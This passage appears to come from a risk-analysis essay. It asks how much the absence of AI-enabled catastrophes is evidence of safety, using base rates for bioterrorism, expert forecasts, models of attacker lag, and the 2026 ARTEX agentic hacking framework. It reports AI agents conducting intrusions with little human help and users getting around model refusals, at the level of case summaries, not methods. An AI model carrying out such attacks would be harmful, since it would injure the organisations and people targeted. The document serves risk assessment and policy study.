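The formula assumes constant rates, which is unrealistic for a technology that changes every few months. If the rates vary, the product (b − a)t becomes the sum of the yearly differences between the two views' rates. Suppose the more worried view is that AI was harmless until the models of the past year, which raised the rate to one catastrophe a decade. Neither view would then have led us to expect a catastrophe in 2023, 2024 or 2025, so only the past year helps to choose between them. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1.1, and belief in the worried view drops from 50 to 48 percent.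 Any delay between the release of a model and its misuse would shrink the useful part of the record further.

### Bounds and estimates from zero events

The likelihood ratio requires two rates to compare. Doctors often face the simpler problem of estimating how common bad reactions could still be when no patient in a trial had one. In *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983), James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained that if none of *n* patients had a reaction, the 95 percent upper bound on the risk per patient is about 3/n. Doctors call this the rule of three. After 300 patients without a reaction, the true risk could still be as high as 1 percent.

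The bound is the largest risk *p* at which a clean run would still have a 5 percent chance of happening. It is the solution of

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For large *n* the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For four years, this approximation gives 75 percent, but the exact solution is 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or about 53 percent a year. The two figures agree if the 75 percent is read as a rate, since an average of 0.75 catastrophes a year means a 53 percent chance of at least one. So by the usual statistical standard, four years without a catastrophe rule out only an annual chance above about 53 percent, slightly more than even. Six months without an event, the period that Gyges counts for computer security, are consistent with a rate as high as six a year.

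The 53 percent is an upper bound, not a best guess. Two traditional formulas estimate the probability of an event in the next trial from a record of *s* events in *n* trials. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession is (s + 1)/(n + 2), and a version based on the work of the statistician Harold Jeffreys is (s + ½)/(n + 1). After four years without an event, Laplace's rule gives 1/6, or 17 percent, for the fifth year, and the Jeffreys version gives 0.5/5, or 10 percent.

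The figures of 53, 17 and 10 percent come from the same four years. The first is the highest yearly risk that the record has not yet ruled out. The other two are estimates of the yearly risk, and they differ because of their starting assumptions. Laplace's rule treats every yearly probability between 0 and 100 percent as equally plausible at the start, which implies a 50 percent chance of catastrophe in the first year. The Jeffreys estimate starts with more weight on probabilities close to 0 and close to 100 percent, so a few quiet years lower it faster.

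The two rules differ in the imaginary data they add to the real data. Laplace's rule adds two years, one of them with a catastrophe, while the Jeffreys estimate adds one year with half a catastrophe. When the real record has no events, the numerator of each estimate comes entirely from the imaginary data. More years without a catastrophe make both estimates smaller, but Laplace's approaches twice the Jeffreys estimate because there are no real events to add to the imaginary ones.

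These formulas also leave out everything else we know, so they would give the same 53, 17 and 10 percent for four years without an alien landing. They show how little can be concluded from the years alone, but they can't be used to estimate the danger from AI.

Engineers faced this problem with software that must almost never fail. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini considered a civil aviation requirement that a critical system fail less than once in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. They showed that someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and watches a system run for *t* hours without failing should give only even odds that it will run for another *t* hours without failing. More generally, the chance that it survives a further *s* hours is t/(t + s).

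Applied to catastrophic misuse, this gives a 50 percent chance that the next four years will be as quiet as the last four, and an 80 percent chance for the next year alone. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that no feasible period of testing could show aircraft software to be as safe as required, though they did not conclude that it was dangerous. Anyone confident of its safety must therefore have got most of that confidence from something else, such as knowledge of how it was built. Someone who thinks catastrophic misuse is very unlikely also needs a source of confidence other than the absence of catastrophes so far, and that source could be a good one.

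### How often biological attacks have happened

One such source is the record from before AI. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) summarises the most thorough recent count of biological terrorism, which comes from a University of Maryland database. The database covers ideologically motivated plots and attacks by non-state groups and individuals with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials between 1990 and 2024. Of its 593 events, 284 were attacks or attempted attacks, and only 28 of those involved a biological agent, or 0.8 a year worldwide. All the biological attacks and attempts since 2011 have used toxins, which are poisons produced by living things. Toxins cannot spread from person to person, so they cannot cause an epidemic.

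Older counts are similar on average but vary a lot. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) cites an earlier risk assessment's total of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, or about one a year. Other estimates it cites for biological crime and terrorism range from 0.35 to 3.5 incidents a year. Many incidents in such lists are threats or hoaxes, which probably explains why Steph Batalis gave Transformer a much lower count.

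These figures leave out whatever the public never hears about. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a study for the research organisation GovAI, gives the example of ricin, a toxin from castor beans. The United States has had about eight public ricin incidents this century, roughly one every three years. Some of the specialists Righetti interviewed felt strongly that more than ten people a year in the country intend to use ricin, which would mean that the public record misses almost all of them.

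Small incidents are only a rough guide to large ones. No terrorist biological attack killed more than 50 people in the 35 years covered by the Maryland database. From that record, the exact upper bound on the risk of an attack that deadly is 8 percent a year, while Laplace's rule gives 2.7 percent and the Jeffreys estimate is 1.4 percent. Even this longer record is therefore compatible with a risk of one such attack every 12 years, and most of it predates chatbots.

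The record is also clean only because it leaves out governments. Millett and Snyder-Beattie count 18 cases in which states used, or may have used, biological weapons between 1915 and 2000. Japanese attacks on Chinese towns caused an average of 330 casualties each, and one started an outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people. Most of the 18 cases predate the international ban on biological weapons, and many occurred during wars between great powers, so they lower their estimate of the annual chance of biological warfare from 20 percent to 10 percent. The base rate over the same century is therefore low for terrorists and much higher for states. For global catastrophes, defined as around 100 million deaths, Millett and Snyder-Beattie write that "there is no historical record on which to draw."

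### Estimates from surveys and models

Because there are so few past attacks to study, researchers have turned to expert judgment. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. Respondents estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change if AI reached various levels of ability. The main results are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*.

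The median expert put the risk of an epidemic caused by people at 0.3 percent for the year, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test about fixing failed laboratory experiments. Both figures include epidemics caused without AI, so AI's contribution is the increase of 1.2 percentage points. Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

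So the live disagreement is whether the risk is still something like 0.3 percent or has risen to something like 1.5 percent. How long would the world have to stay quiet before the clean record could settle it? If we ask for odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the lower rate, starting from even odds, we need

exp((0.015 − 0.003)t) = 20

The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so *t* is 3/0.012, and reaching a ratio of 20 would take 250 years without an event. The four years so far give a ratio of 1.05. The world could be five times more dangerous than it was before AI, and even a lifetime without events would not be strong evidence against that.

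Righetti's GovAI study reaches similar numbers by building a model instead of asking for a total. It covers only attacks by one to five people, without direction from a state or a terrorist organisation, that start an epidemic killing more than 10,000. The model multiplies six factors:

people with the education and money × chance they can make a virus × chance they avoid being stopped × chance they try in a given year × chance of an epidemic × deaths per epidemic

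Righetti estimates that about 150,000 people worldwide have a doctorate in laboratory biology and enough money for the equipment. Around 20 percent of them could make a virus such as influenza, and 67 percent of those could get the materials and avoid detection, which leaves about 20,000 people. If 0.3 per million of them try each year, this group would carry out an attack about once in 165 years. After adding the larger but less skilled groups and assuming that one release in five starts an epidemic, Righetti estimates a yearly risk of 0.15 percent.

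The second calculation assumes that AI lets an extra 10 percent of people with science degrees make influenza, and that it gives good advice on planning an attack. The number of people able to make a virus rises from 89,000 to 981,000. The risk rises by a smaller factor, from 0.15 to about 1 percent a year, because the calculation assumes that people without doctorates are less likely to try. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave slightly lower estimates of the risk, rising from 0.1 to 0.6 percent. None of these estimates account for new safeguards.

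Neither study is very precise. Righetti's 90 percent range for the risk without AI assistance runs from 0.02 to 1.4 percent, a factor of 70. The two studies also aren't independent, because Righetti worked on both and used answers from the survey to help set values in the model. Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a numerical danger threshold for biological misuse but decided there was too little evidence to support one. The figures of 0.3 and 1.5 percent are therefore only rough estimates.

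But the argument does not depend on the exact values, because a few years without an event are far too few to test any estimate this small.

Another survey suggests that a sceptic could use trial results instead. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters almost the same question about 2028, counting laboratory accidents as well as attacks. The median answer was again 0.3 percent, although a quarter said 0.005 percent or less and another quarter 1 percent or more. The forecasters then learned the result of the Active Site trial, in which AI had given novices no significant help with laboratory work. They had expected 27 percent of the novices with AI to complete the core tasks, but only 5 percent did.

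Among the 65 forecasters who answered a second time, the median risk fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Someone whose uncertainty about the rate follows the simplest standard curve (an exponential distribution) with an average of 0.3 percent would need 167 years without an event to justify the same change, whereas the trial took eight weeks. The trial could also have raised the estimate. When asked to imagine a later trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, the forecasters gave a median risk of 0.7 percent.

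Years without an event are stronger evidence when the threshold for an event is lower, but still not enough to show that the risk is low. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from mid-2026, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70 percent. Spread evenly over the period, these forecasts come to 4 or 5 percent a year. The figure for misuse alone would be lower, because the total includes accidents, and participants mentioned cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure more often than deliberate use of AI as a weapon. Even at 5 percent a year, the chance of four years without such an event is more than 80 percent.

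The number of quiet years needed for odds of 20 to 1 is always about 3 divided by the difference between the rates:

| Lower yearly rate | Higher yearly rate | Quiet years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | One a year | 3 |
| 0.3% | One a decade | 31 |
| 0.3% | 4% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 survey) | 81 |
| 0.3% | 1.5% (Williams and colleagues) | 250 |
| 0.15% | 1.05% (Righetti) | 330 |
| 0.1% | 0.6% (Righetti's reviewers) | 600 |

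### A billion users

A natural reply is that we should count opportunities for misuse rather than years. If a billion people use AI, and each of them could have tried to do something terrible with it, then there have been billions of trials without a catastrophe, which sounds like far better evidence than four years without one.

The rule of three shows why it is not. A billion users over four years make four billion user-years. With no catastrophe in that time, the upper bound on the rate is 3 divided by four billion, or 0.75 per billion users per year. This is a tiny number, but it is the risk from one user. To get the risk to the world, we have to multiply by the number of users:

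3 / (1 billion × 4 years) × 1 billion = 0.75 a year

The billion cancels out, so the bound is the same 0.75 a year that we get from four years alone. Counting conversations instead of users would give a smaller bound per conversation than per user, but multiplying it by the number of conversations a year would again give 0.75 a year.

The reply is appealing because it works for risks that people face one at a time. A passenger wants to know how dangerous one flight is, so millions of safe flights are reassuring. For a pandemic or an attack on the power grid, the relevant risk is that any of the billion users causes it, so a risk that is negligible per user can be serious in total. Righetti's 1 percent a year, shared among a billion users, is one chance in 100 billion per user per year. That is 75 times smaller than the bound, so the billions of harmless trials are compatible with a 1 percent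 annual risk.

The absence of catastrophes among so many users refutes some claims. If AI turned one in a million of its billion users into a mass killer each year, there would be a thousand such killers a year, and we would have noticed. But the serious warnings are about a handful of people, so this argument doesn't refute them.

The same cancellation happens if we count attempts instead of users. None of the 28 biological attacks and attempts in Binder's summary killed more than 50 people, so the upper bound on the chance that an attempt does so is about 10 percent. At 0.8 attempts a year, that gives 8 percent a year, the same bound we got from 35 years without such an attack. Counting attempts is useful when their number changes. If AI led to ten times as many attempts, each with the same chance of success as before, the yearly risk would be ten times higher. Having more users is then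 a reason to expect more attempts, which makes the record from years with fewer attempts less reassuring.

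## How long exploitation lags behind capability

The calculations so far treat every month since a capability appeared as a full month of exposure. That overstates the record, because attackers need time to put a new tool to use. The lag between a capability becoming available and its first harmful use at scale has five stages:

1. The capability exists. A model can do the dangerous task, though perhaps only inside the company that built it.
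2. Attackers gain access. The developer releases the model, someone publishes an open-weight model that is nearly as good, or users find a way around the refusals.
3. Attackers learn that it helps. They try it, compare it with what they already use, and come to trust it.
4. They prepare. They gather money, people and materials, and test what they have made.
5. They act.

Attackers may have to build software before they can exploit what a released model can do. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had disrupted a campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group against about 30 organisations. Its model Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work independently, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*. Anthropic later wrote that the campaign used no more techniques than less dangerous attackers use, and stood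 out because an AI agent coordinated the techniques. Anthropic expects that the software attackers build around a model will come to distinguish dangerous attackers from the rest. So a model can have an ability for months before most attackers have the software to exploit it.

Evidence conflicts on whether criminals are still learning to use AI. Hughes and colleagues found in early 2026 that AI had changed little on underground forums. According to SiliconANGLE's *Criminals have moved AI out of testing and into daily use* (2026), the threat intelligence company Flashpoint found that criminals were well past experimenting in the first half of the year. Flashpoint counted more than 22 million posts that mentioned criminal AI toolkits. The count measures discussion rather than attacks, and Flashpoint sells protection against criminals. But the company also found that much of the tooling had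 moved out of public view, where a study of open forums would miss it.

Preparation is the stage that varies most between kinds of attack. A hacker needs a server and an account with an AI provider, while someone who wants to make a pathogen needs a laboratory, materials and practice. Aum Shinrikyo spent years on this stage.

### Effective exposure

If new plots begin at a steady rate once a capability is available, and each takes some time to carry out, then the most recent plots have had almost no time to finish. Each moment of the record should therefore be weighted by the chance that a plot begun then would have finished by now.

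The simplest assumption is that lags follow an exponential distribution with an average of *m*. The chance that a plot finishes within a time *u* of its start is then 1 − e^(−u/m). Adding up these chances over a period of length *t* gives

effective exposure = t − m(1 − e^(−t/m))

If a capability has been available for 18 months, about the age of the strongest models of mid-2025, and the average lag is two years, then t/m is 0.75 and e^(−0.75) is 0.47. The amount to subtract is 24 × 0.53, or 12.7 months. This removes about 70 percent of the calendar time and leaves 5.3 months.

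| Average lag | After 6 months | After 18 months | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 5.0 months | 17 months | 47 months |
| 1 year | 1.3 months | 8.7 months | 36 months |
| 2 years | 0.7 months | 5.3 months | 27 months |
| 5 years | 0.3 months | 2.4 months | 15 months |

When the period t is much shorter than the average lag m, effective exposure is roughly t²/2m, so doubling the period nearly quadruples the exposure. When t is much longer than m, effective exposure approaches t − m, the full period minus one average lag.

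The likelihood ratio is calculated from effective exposure instead of calendar time. With no lag, eighteen months without a catastrophe favour a rate of 0.3 percent a year over one catastrophe a decade by 1.16 to 1. With an average lag of two years, the ratio falls to 1.04 to 1. The choice of lag matters even more for the six months that Gyges counts in computer security. They amount to five months of exposure if the average lag is one month, but only three weeks if it is two years.

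The exponential curve probably overstates exposure in the early months, because it makes very short lags the most common. Real plotters have to gain access, learn, prepare and act, in that order. If each stage took six months on average, the average total would still be two years, but few plots would finish quickly, and 18 months of availability would leave about two months of effective exposure instead of the five that the exponential curve gives. Someone already planning an attack can start using AI halfway through, though, which shortens the lag. The formula gives a correction of about the right size, and anyone who uses it still has to find a value for the average lag, *m*.

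### Dynamite, ransom and software flaws

In past cases, the lag has ranged from days to decades. Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867. In December 1875 a swindler's time bomb, meant to sink an insured ship at sea, went off on the quay at Bremerhaven in Germany and killed about 80 people. Political bombers followed later. The Russian revolutionary group Narodnaya Volya tried to blow up the tsar's train in November 1879, and Irish republicans began their dynamite campaign in British cities in 1881. The lag was 8, 12 or 14 years, depending on which attackers one counts.

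Yet Narodnaya Volya was founded only in 1879 and was using dynamite within months. For most of the 12 years before its first bomb, no organised group wanted one. Some of the apparent lag in exploiting a technology can therefore be a shortage of people with a motive, and nobody in 1875 could have distinguished the two from the absence of such bombings.

Ransomware took even longer. In a 1996 paper, the cryptographers Adam Young and Moti Yung described how a malicious program could encrypt a victim's files so that only the attacker could restore them, for a price. Criminals tried the idea on a small scale in the following decade, but it became a mass business only around 2013, with CryptoLocker, 17 years after the paper. Until Bitcoin appeared in 2009, criminals had no convenient way to collect money from thousands of strangers without revealing who they were. Damage did not reach the scale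 of SB 53's threshold until May 2017, when the WannaCry attack locked computers in some 150 countries. Common estimates put its cost in the billions of dollars.

The lag is far shorter for ordinary software flaws. According to Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, the average time between the release of a fix for a flaw and the first attack exploiting it fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 32 days in 2021 and 2022, and to five days in 2023. Researchers have since found attackers using AI to shorten the interval further, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* newsletter.

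The length of the lag depends mainly on what else attackers need. People who exploit software flaws already have targets, skills and a way to make money, so they need only a new flaw. The inventors of digital extortion in 1996 had a method but no way to collect payment. A biological attacker with a helpful chatbot is closer to their position, because the attacker still has to do the laboratory work.

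All these figures are also biased because they come from technologies that attackers did eventually use. Mandiant's averages, for example, leave out the great majority of flaws, which nobody is known to have exploited. The historical lags therefore show how long attackers might take to adopt a capability that is still unused, if they ever do, but they are not evidence that attackers will adopt it.

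### ARTEX

For AI itself, the best documented lag is that of ARTEX, one of the frameworks behind the intrusions of autumn 2026. It is a tool for penetration testing, in which a security team looks for a system's weaknesses by breaking into it with the owner's permission. According to Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026), a developer using the name Autumn-27 published it on GitHub, a code-sharing site, in July 2026. The FBI traced malicious use back to at least August.

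The first widely noticed victims were South Korean banks. Breaches that came to light on 30 September affected at least seven financial institutions and exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people, according to Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*. On 8 October the developer withdrew the code and announced that there would be no further public versions because of the misuse.

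By then a state-aligned group was using ARTEX. Microsoft reported on 21 October that Storm-0940, which is linked to the Chinese government, had been breaking into organisations with it since September. The group had also used it to attack customers of ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other firms' computers. Greig (2026) reports in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* that there were more than 111,000 failed log-ins on 11 October alone and that most of the group's attempts failed.

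A second China-linked group, Vapor Panda, began a campaign on 17 October. Within 11 days it had targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries and defence agencies, according to *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (Kapko, 2026). CrowdStrike, the security company that tracked the campaign, recorded about 45 attacks by AI agents of all kinds in September and had counted 126 in October by the 30th.

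Accounts of the damage differ, and the larger figures should be treated with caution. CrowdStrike told Kapko that about 70 percent of Vapor Panda's targets, or roughly 140, were compromised, but that count includes cases in which it had only moderate confidence. *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the attackers got far enough to plant malware at nine. In the ConnectWise case, gHale's *ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework Advisory* (2026) repeats an FBI statement that the attack enabled access to more than 2,250 customer environments. The Hacker News, citing Microsoft, gives 2,250 as the number the agents tried to enter.

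Removing the code did not stop its spread. An English translation appeared on GitHub the same day and had almost 18,500 stars, the site's equivalent of bookmarks, by 24 November. The original had collected no more than about 2,000. Researchers can count ARTEX installations because many operators leave the control page, or console, visible on the internet. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) gives these figures:

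| Measure | Count |
|---|---|
| New consoles per week in August | fewer than 10 |
| New consoles per week after the removal on 8 October | 900 to 1,300 |
| All consoles seen from 1 June to 24 November | 8,427 |
| Of these, first seen after the removal | 7,596 |
| Online in the final week | about 4,200 |

The count includes researchers and legitimate testers, and it counts a console twice if it moves to a new address. The removal also may not have caused the surge, because headlines about bank hacks and Chinese spies appeared in the same weeks. Judging by the figures, more than 700 consoles had already appeared in September and early October, so the growth began before the developer withdrew the code.

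Abuse began within about a month of the tool's publication, a state-linked group had joined in after two months, and mass adoption came after three. About a year after the campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, almost anyone could do what only one state-backed group had previously been known to do. This second period is longer because it includes the time it took someone to build and publish the tool, as well as the time attackers took to adopt it.

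ARTEX also nearly eliminated the learning stage. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told ABC News, for *What is ARTEX* (2026), that would-be hackers once had the intent but lacked the skill, and that "now you only need the intent to be successful." He overstates the change, given how often Storm-0940 failed, but his comment does suggest that a lag of about a month is reasonable for AI-assisted intrusions. If so, nearly all the time since July counts as exposure, which comes to about four months. In that time attackers have mostly stolen data and spied, and no known ARTEX attack has crossed the threshold for a catastrophe.

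### A moving target

ARTEX contains no AI model of its own. Its users connect whichever model they like, and most attackers have chosen cheap Chinese ones. If a much stronger model comes out next month, thousands of people will already have the software to use it. ARTEX's record since July comes from its use with 2026 models, so it is only weak evidence about what people could do with ARTEX and later models.

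The same problem affects the whole record since 2022. An issue of Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*, apparently from December 2025, quoted the testing company Irregular Labs as saying that models had struggled with "basic logic" and had limited coding ability only 18 months earlier. Even people who think today's models are very dangerous should therefore have expected no AI-enabled cyber catastrophe in 2023 and early 2024.

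The lag starts again with each new capability. If models gain an important new ability every year and the average lag is two years, each generation will have been available for 12 months and had 2.6 months of effective exposure when the next one arrives. Exposure for the new generation then starts from zero. However long the overall record becomes, it never includes more than 2.6 months of effective exposure for the newest models.

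This is an extreme case, because a new model does not completely restart the clock. The Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* argues that recent models fit long-term trends rather than representing a sudden jump. In early 2025, when the best scores on a software engineering test were about 60 percent, researchers extended the trend to predict 87 percent for early 2026, which was about right. If abilities grow this smoothly, last year's model is a partial guide to this year's. Attackers who learned to work with one model also don't have to start over with the next. And old models remain in use, so the evidence that they are safe keeps accumulating.

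A clock restarts fully only when a model can do something that matters to an attacker and that earlier models could not do. In biology, this may have happened in April 2025, when OpenAI's o3 matched a top team of virologists on the test described earlier, or in December 2025, when OpenAI gave its warning about GPT-5.2. With a two-year lag, the effective exposure by early December 2026 is about six months from the first date and two and a half months from the second, both far short of the four years in premise 1.

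### Can a lag excuse any silence?

A sceptic will object that this reasoning can't be tested. However long we go without a catastrophe, a worried analyst can reply that attackers are still preparing, or that the relevant model came out only recently.

The objection is partly right. Suppose two forecasts both predict an eventual rate of one catastrophe a year, but one assumes an average lag of one year and the other assumes ten. Four years without a catastrophe had about a 5 percent chance under the first forecast and a 50 percent chance under the second. The ten-year forecast fits the quiet period better only because it predicted few catastrophes in those years. It should get little credit for that unless its supporters had a reason, before the quiet period began, to expect a ten-year lag.

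But a lag of stated length can explain the absence of catastrophes only for a limited time, because an average lag of *m* never removes more than *m* from the record. After 20 years without a catastrophe, the ten-year view would imply 11 years of effective exposure and a chance of about one in 85,000 of going that long without one. A lag can explain any record if analysts lengthen it each time a deadline passes.

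An analyst who relies on a lag should be able to say which stage is slow and why, as one can with the extortionists who had no way to collect payment. The later stages usually leave traces, because people who are learning ask questions and compare tools, and people who are preparing buy things, recruit others and make mistakes. Such traces were plentiful in computer crime before the autumn wave, but hardly any have appeared in public for biological weapons since 2022, apart from some former Boko Haram members' openness to mass-casualty weapons.

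That silence is still compatible with a lag of a few years, because the plausible starting dates are so recent. It will become harder to explain. By the end of 2029 a two-year lag would excuse less than two of the nearly five years since April 2025. If police and intelligence services have by then found nobody trying to use AI to make a pathogen, the more natural explanation will be that very few people want to. (Some attackers may also delay or hide on purpose, which is a different excuse with its own evidence.)

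The starting date for counting time without a catastrophe needs the same discipline. It is fair to restart the count at a particular model if one can name something it does that its predecessors couldn't, preferably something identified before the absence of catastrophes needed explaining. If the count restarted at every release, the record could never be evidence about the risk.

### Scoring dated warnings

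Forecasts that give dates can be tested, and the most quoted date in this dispute is Dario Amodei's. In July 2023, Amodei told a US Senate subcommittee that some steps in making biological weapons required knowledge that could not be found in textbooks or with a search engine, and that AI could fill in some of those steps, but incompletely and unreliably. He extrapolated to the systems expected in two to three years and saw a "substantial risk" that, without suitable safeguards from developers and governments, AI would be able to fill in all the missing pieces, which he said would enable many more people to carry out a large-scale attack.

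This was a prediction about a capability, though people sometimes remember it as a prediction that a biological attack would happen by 2026. The predicted risk was substantial rather than certain, and conditional on missing safeguards. The absence of an attack between July 2025 and July 2026, the window it covered, does not show that the prediction was wrong.

It is less clear whether the capability arrived. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution that July. But these were the companies' own judgments, and being unable to rule out significant help does not show that a model fills in every missing piece. The Active Site trial is evidence against AI supplying laboratory skill. So the part of the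 forecast about knowledge came true roughly on time, but nobody has publicly shown that AI supplies the practical skill. The condition in the forecast was also only partly met, because the companies did add safeguards.

In December 2008, a commission created by the US Congress and led by the former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent warned that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013, unless governments acted decisively and with great urgency. The forecast was wrong, unless one counts the ricin letters that people posted to President Obama and others in 2013, which killed nobody. The commission could hardly claim that governments had heeded its warning, since in 2010 it gave the United States a failing grade for its preparations against a biological attack.

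How much such a miss should cost depends on the probability the forecaster gave and on what the rivals said. If the forecaster put the chance of an event at *p* and a sceptic put it at *q*, and the event did not happen, the forecaster's standing relative to the sceptic should be multiplied by

(1 − p) / (1 − q)

If the commission put the probability of an attack at 50 percent and a sceptic put it at 5 percent, the absence of an attack multiplies the commission's credibility relative to the sceptic's by 0.50/0.95, or 0.53, so one miss roughly halves it. If Amodei's "substantial risk" means 30 percent, and one decides that the capability he predicted did not arrive, the factor is 0.70/0.95, or 0.74, and he loses about a quarter of his relative credibility. If one decides that it did arrive, his relative credibility rises by a factor of 0.30/0.05, or six. Someone who had been 95 percent sure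 of an attack would keep only about a twentieth. Three failed warnings at 50 percent would leave about a seventh. If a forecaster quietly moves a deadline, the missed one should be counted before anyone considers the new one.

Forecasters lose less credibility when a vague forecast fails, but they should also gain less when it succeeds. In January 2024 the NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. It didn't say how large the increase would be, so almost any rise would have made the forecast correct. In November 2026 the agency reported a marked rise, which had begun about eight months after the forecast period ended.

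Sceptics' forecasts should face the same test. In the newsletter that quoted Irregular Labs, Axios added that fully autonomous AI cyberattacks "remain out of reach." This has held up literally, since humans still chose the targets in the campaigns that investigators had documented by December 2026, but it stopped being reassuring in less than a year. Gyges' forecast that computer security is almost out of danger has no date, so nobody will be able to score it.

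These cases suggest a pattern, but there are too few to establish it. Forecasts about capability have tended to be right or too late. The trend in software engineering held, and AI matched the virologists years earlier than most participants in the survey by Williams and colleagues expected. The commission's forecast of an attack, however, was too early. A forecaster can be good at predicting what models will be able to do and still be poor at predicting what people will do with them, so a good record on capability justifies only limited trust in forecasts of how people will use it.

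## When attackers have reason to hide

Some delays are deliberate. A group or government that could attack today may prefer to wait, and one that has already attacked may prefer that nobody finds out. Attackers can hide three things, and each undermines a different part of the argument from a clean record:

- They can hide a capability and hold it in reserve. It is then false that anyone able to cause a catastrophe would have tried by now.
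- They can hide an attack, for example by making a poisoning look like a natural outbreak. Premise 2 assumes that attacks are visible, and this one is not.
- They can hide the part AI played. Premise 3 may then be false, because a catastrophe that everyone knows about could have been AI-enabled without anyone counting it.

### Saving a weapon for the right day

Double agents, cracked codes and new weapons can all surprise an opponent, but using them usually risks revealing them. In *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, the political scientist Robert Axelrod (1979) worked out when an owner should take that risk and when to save the resource for something more important. In the Second World War, for example, British intelligence controlled Germany's spies in Britain and had them send home largely accurate reports for years. That record helped convince the Germans when the same spies lied about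 where the Allies would land in 1944.

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, applied the idea to computer attacks. The resource in their model is a means of exploiting a weakness in a particular target's computers, and three quantities determine when to use it:

- The stakes are what the owner would gain by using the resource now. The owner knows today's stakes, but knows only how often stakes of each size will come up in future.
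- Stealth, *S*, is the chance that the resource will still work next year if the owner uses it now.
- Persistence, *P*, is the chance that it will still work next year if the owner leaves it alone.

Since the owner can't control the stakes, the best policy is to pick a threshold and act only when the stakes reach it. Let *p* be the chance that they reach it in a given year, *G* the average gain when they do, and *w* the value today of a gain that comes a year later (0.9 means 90 percent). The value of the resource, *V*, is then

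V = p(G + wSV) + (1 − p)wPV

The first term covers years in which the owner acts, collects the gain and may still have a working resource afterwards. The second covers years of waiting. Solving for *V* gives

V = pG / [(1 − wP) + pw(P − S)]

and the best threshold is the one that makes *V* largest.

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this by setting each year's stakes with the roll of a die. Suppose persistence is 0.8, stealth is 0.4 and *w* is 0.9. An owner who acts on a 3 or higher does so in four years out of six and gains an average of 4.5 each time. The top of the fraction is 3 and the bottom is 0.28 + 0.24, so the resource is worth 5.77. It would be worth 5.47 if the owner acted every year, so waiting for higher stakes adds very little.

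But the biggest events in international affairs matter far more than typical ones. Axelrod and Iliev represent this by making the six payoffs 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. With the same persistence and stealth, the formula gives these values:

| Act when the die shows at least | Years with an attack | Value if stakes run 1 to 6 | Value if stakes double from 1 to 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all | 5.47 | 16.4 |
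| 2 | 5 in 6 | 5.75 | 17.8 |
| 3 | 4 in 6 | 5.77 | 19.2 |
| 4 | 3 in 6 | 5.43 | 20.3 |
| 5 | 2 in 6 | 4.58 | 20.0 |
| 6 | 1 in 6 | 2.94 | 15.7 |

With doubling stakes, the owner does best to wait for a 4 or higher, and so stays quiet half the time. Higher persistence or lower stealth would raise the threshold further.

If observers know the stakes have stayed below the threshold, they should expect a rival to do nothing whether or not it has the weapon. The quiet is equally probable in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1, however long the quiet lasts. Axelrod and Iliev warn defenders not to judge their own vulnerability by what they see when stakes are low or moderate. The years since 2022 have included no war between the United States and China, so they are very poor evidence about what either country could do to the other's power grid with AI in wartime.

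Axelrod argued in 1979 that better means of observation may increase the potential for surprise, and that leaders may be overconfident about predicting their opponents just when the stakes become large.

### How long secret flaws stay secret

The model requires a figure for persistence, and the best known one comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017), a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. The study analysed 207 exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws the public doesn't know about. They dated from 2002 to 2016 and came from a private research group, some of whose members had worked for governments, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*.

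The flaws stayed secret for 6.9 years on average. A quarter became public within about 18 months, and another quarter stayed secret for more than 9.5 years. In a typical year, outsiders independently found and disclosed 5.7 percent of the group's stock.

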